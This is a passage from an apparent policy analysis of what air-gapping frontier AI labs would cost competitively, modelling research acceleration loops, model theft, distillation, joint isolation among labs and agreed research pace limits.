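With their rough figures, *s* is about 0.59 (1 × 6.5 × 0.09). They assume that algorithmic efficiency rises in proportion to cumulative research effort, which gives that link a strength of 1. Efficiency then raises capability with a strength of about 6.5, on a scale based on Epoch AI's index. For the effect of capability on research, they use the 9 percent gain per index point from Anthropic's staff survey. A gain of 15 percent per point, the threshold given earlier, would raise *s* to about 1.

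Their model also shows the effect of a small pace loss, although they don't apply it to isolation. In its simplest form, a lab's algorithmic efficiency *A* grows at a rate *k* × *A*^*s*, where *k* is a constant for a connected lab. For an isolated lab, *k* is multiplied by (1 − *d*), where *d* is the pace loss. If *s* is below 1, the isolated lab's efficiency eventually settles at (1 − *d*)^(1/(1 − *s*)) times the connected lab's. The table gives the result for two pace losses.

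| Strength of the loop (*s*) | Efficiency with a 10% pace loss | Efficiency with a 20% pace loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI doesn't help research) | 90% of the connected lab's | 80% |
| 0.59 (the rough estimate) | 78% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 11% |
| 1 or more | Gap can grow without limit | Gap can grow without limit |

At the estimated strength *s*, a pace loss *d* of 10 percent leaves the isolated lab less than two index points behind, a disadvantage a frontier lab could tolerate. If *s* is 0.9, the same loss leaves the lab with about a third of its rival's efficiency. A modest rise in *s* therefore matters far more than a modest rise in *d*.

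The effect of a head start also differs above and below 1. Below 1, the advantage of starting first fades, and the pace loss determines who ends up ahead. Above 1, small differences grow in favour of whichever lab gets through the early stages sooner, so an isolated lab with a long enough head start would pull away from its connected rivals, while one whose head start was slightly too short would fall far behind. Cunningham and colleagues warn that in a self-sustaining acceleration, even small gaps in technical skill could become large gaps in capability and power.

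The estimate of 0.59 relies on the staff survey, so it is probably too high for now, though it may rise as models improve. Cunningham and Whitfill, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Independent evidence is mixed. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but IFP reports that Epoch AI's own benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

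An acceleration could also run out. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until that part reaches its limit or another part holds back the whole process. For example, if the code on the chips already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, that speed can at most double. An isolated lab would reach the same limit later and close that part of the gap.

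In a more extreme example from *AI 2027*, AI makes research on algorithms a hundred times faster. The cost of training a model of a given quality then halves every 3.65 days, but only five to ten times before progress levels off. A connected lab would get through those halvings in 18 to 37 days. An isolated lab working at half the speed would need 37 to 73 days, so it would be far behind for a few weeks and then catch up. How much that delay would matter depends on what its rival did in the meantime.

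### Three judgements about the cost

The people who have argued most directly about isolation and competition disagree widely, and all of them relied on judgement rather than measurement.

In *AI 2027*, the leading American company protects a model of about 10 terabytes by closing many of its data centres' high-bandwidth internet connections. A thief would then need more than three months to copy the weights. Kokotajlo and his co-authors judge that this slows the company's progress relatively little. They may well be right, but the measure is far milder than an air gap because it limits how fast data can leave while staff and agents can still use the internet.

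The scenario also includes something closer to an isolated lab. China gathers its best researchers and much of its computing power in a single air-gapped zone with secure housing. Despite the air gap, the Chinese lab gets to within two months of the American leader, helped by a stolen model and state backing.

A commenter called jbash took nearly the opposite view in an online discussion of SL5, writing that the security that labs would need, if it is possible at all, "would basically shut them down", and that whichever lab refused to adopt it would take the lead. In an earlier career in formal security, jbash had often told clients what the protection they wanted would require. The clients would refuse, then usually install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent.

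If jbash is right, *d* is close to 1 and almost no head start is long enough. OpenAI's experience since October 2026 is some evidence against this, because the company restarted frontier training without live internet access and kept it running. But jbash was talking about all the requirements for SL5, including those on suppliers, and no frontier lab has tried them. The experience with clients is also better evidence that companies won't isolate themselves than that they would fail if they did.

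In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt argued that a lab whose research AI has made ten times faster should have SL5 security for its weights, and soon afterwards for its algorithmic secrets. By SL5 he meant that one of China's highest-priority cyber operations would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. He thought labs were not on track for this and expected a scramble.

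It's hard to say how close labs are to Greenblatt's threshold, because METR's estimate for Anthropic (twofold) is below it and the estimate by Anthropic's staff (twelvefold) is above it. Greenblatt distinguished between faster progress and more labour. He accepted that security might matter less if only labour had grown tenfold and something else was limiting research, but he would still want SL5.

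Greenblatt and jbash could both be right, in which case a lab would need a level of security that it couldn't adopt without losing its lead. But this argument leaves out what the lab's rivals would lose when they could no longer copy its work.

### What isolation takes away from rivals

The lead condition treats the rival's pace as fixed. If the rival has been stealing from the lab, isolation slows both of them.

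Kokotajlo and his co-authors guessed that stealing the leading company's model in early 2026 would speed up China's algorithmic progress by nearly 50 percent. They attribute about half of all AI progress to algorithms, so China's overall pace would rise by about 25 percent. Suppose a rival needs 24 months to reach some capability with the stolen model and 30 months without it. If isolation prevents the theft, a lab with 20 months of work left could slow down by about 33 percent and still arrive first, compared with about 17 percent if the model were stolen. Even with no head start, and so 24 months of work left, the lab could slow down by about 20 percent.

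Theft can also wipe out much of the lead. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese lab is about six months behind in mid-2026 and about two months behind in autumn 2027, after stealing a model. With a year to go, a two-month lead offsets a 17 percent loss of pace, and a six-month lead offsets a 50 percent loss. The scenario's figures are guesses, but if the real figures are similar, an air gap that prevented such a theft would be worth a large slowdown.

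An air gap does much less to slow a competitor that doesn't steal. If OpenAI isolated itself, Google DeepMind would presumably carry on at nearly the same speed. *AI 2027* puts the leading company's competitors only three to nine months behind, so an isolated lab could stay ahead of a Chinese competitor but lose to an American one. The lab's investors would not consider that a good result, though the American government might.

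There is little evidence on how far behind rivals are today. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in performance. If that is a fair comparison, the American lead in released models may be only a few months. The lead in unreleased models could be longer, since labs use their best models internally before releasing them. A lab considering isolation should probably plan for the shorter lead. With a three-month lead and two years to go, it could slow by only about 13 percent without falling behind.

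Kimi K3 also shows a way of copying that an air gap wouldn't stop. The White House has accused Moonshot of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A rival can collect those outputs as a paying customer, without access to the lab's research network. Most AI companies forbid this in their terms, but legal experts told Fortune that the law is unclear. An isolated lab that served customers from a separate network would still be exposed. It could give rivals less to copy by releasing models later, but would lose revenue.

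An isolated lab can still learn from everyone else by bringing in copies of what they publish. If screening delays outside ideas by three weeks, the lab's effective head start shrinks by three weeks at most, and the delay doesn't grow over time as the loss from slower research does.

### Isolating together

Steven Adler's doubt about air-gapping data centres concerned a company that did it alone, according to InfoCom. If a rival isolates itself too and suffers a pace loss of *r*, the rival needs *T* / (1 − *r*) months, and the first lab keeps its lead if

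*L* > *T* × (*d* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Suppose isolation slows one lab by 20 percent and its rival by 15 percent. To avoid being overtaken within 24 months, the slower lab needs a head start of 1.4 months, compared with 4.8 months if the rival stays connected. If isolation slows both labs by the same fraction, neither needs a head start.

The October restrictions worked a little like this. OpenAI and Anthropic acted within two weeks of each other, so neither gave the other as large an advantage as it would have by acting alone. They restricted different things, though, so they probably didn't slow down by the same amount.

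Labs that isolate together can still fall behind labs that stay connected, but joint isolation can reduce the lead they need to protect against. Suppose a leading lab's closest competitor is three months behind and the next one is six months behind. If the leader and its closest competitor isolate on the same terms, the leader only has to stay ahead of the lab six months behind. The slowdown it can absorb over two years without losing its lead then rises from about 13 percent to 25 percent.

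Labs can isolate themselves together only if they are all ready at about the same time. If only one lab had prepared, it might have to operate alone behind an air gap for years while the others built theirs. Thiergart and colleagues want frontier labs to be able to switch on isolation within six months, which would help. They say they tried to allow for competition and the need to keep innovating quickly. Their acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, although this doesn't mean either endorses the proposal. A common design would make it easier for labs to accept similar delays.

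A lab that waits to switch on SL5 also loses pace for less time. If it isolated itself for only the last 12 of 24 months and lost 20 percent of its pace while isolated, it would need a head start of 2.4 months instead of 4.8. But an air gap can't recover anything that a rival stole during the first year. At the tenfold speed that worries Greenblatt, a lab would also make five years of progress at the old pace during the six months it spent switching on its defences, so it would have to decide well before it reached that speed.

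In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP found the term vague and suggested setting thresholds for the research activities most likely to cause severe harm. A lab that crossed one would have incentives to move people and computing power to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. IFP also wanted any such policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries.

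If labs agreed to limit the pace of their research, an isolated lab could keep up with rivals that stayed connected. Suppose labs could do research at ten times the old pace but agreed to stay at five. A lab that lost 20 percent of its pace to isolation could still work at eight times the old pace, so it would keep up with its connected rivals at the limit. It would fall behind only if isolation cut its pace by more than half.

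IFP doesn't propose such a number, and a lab would accept one only if it could check that its rivals were obeying it. This would be difficult because even a lab's own staff find its research speed hard to measure. An inspector could more easily check whether a building has an outside network connection, so labs might agree on isolation before they agree on a speed limit. IFP recommends building a data centre designed for outside verification, and using the American government's AI talks with China to prepare for checks between the two countries. It also asks defence and intelligence agencies to help develop common guidelines for protecting model weights and to test them in a government facility. The agencies could also use the test to measure how much the protections slow research, if they let researchers and their AI agents work there.
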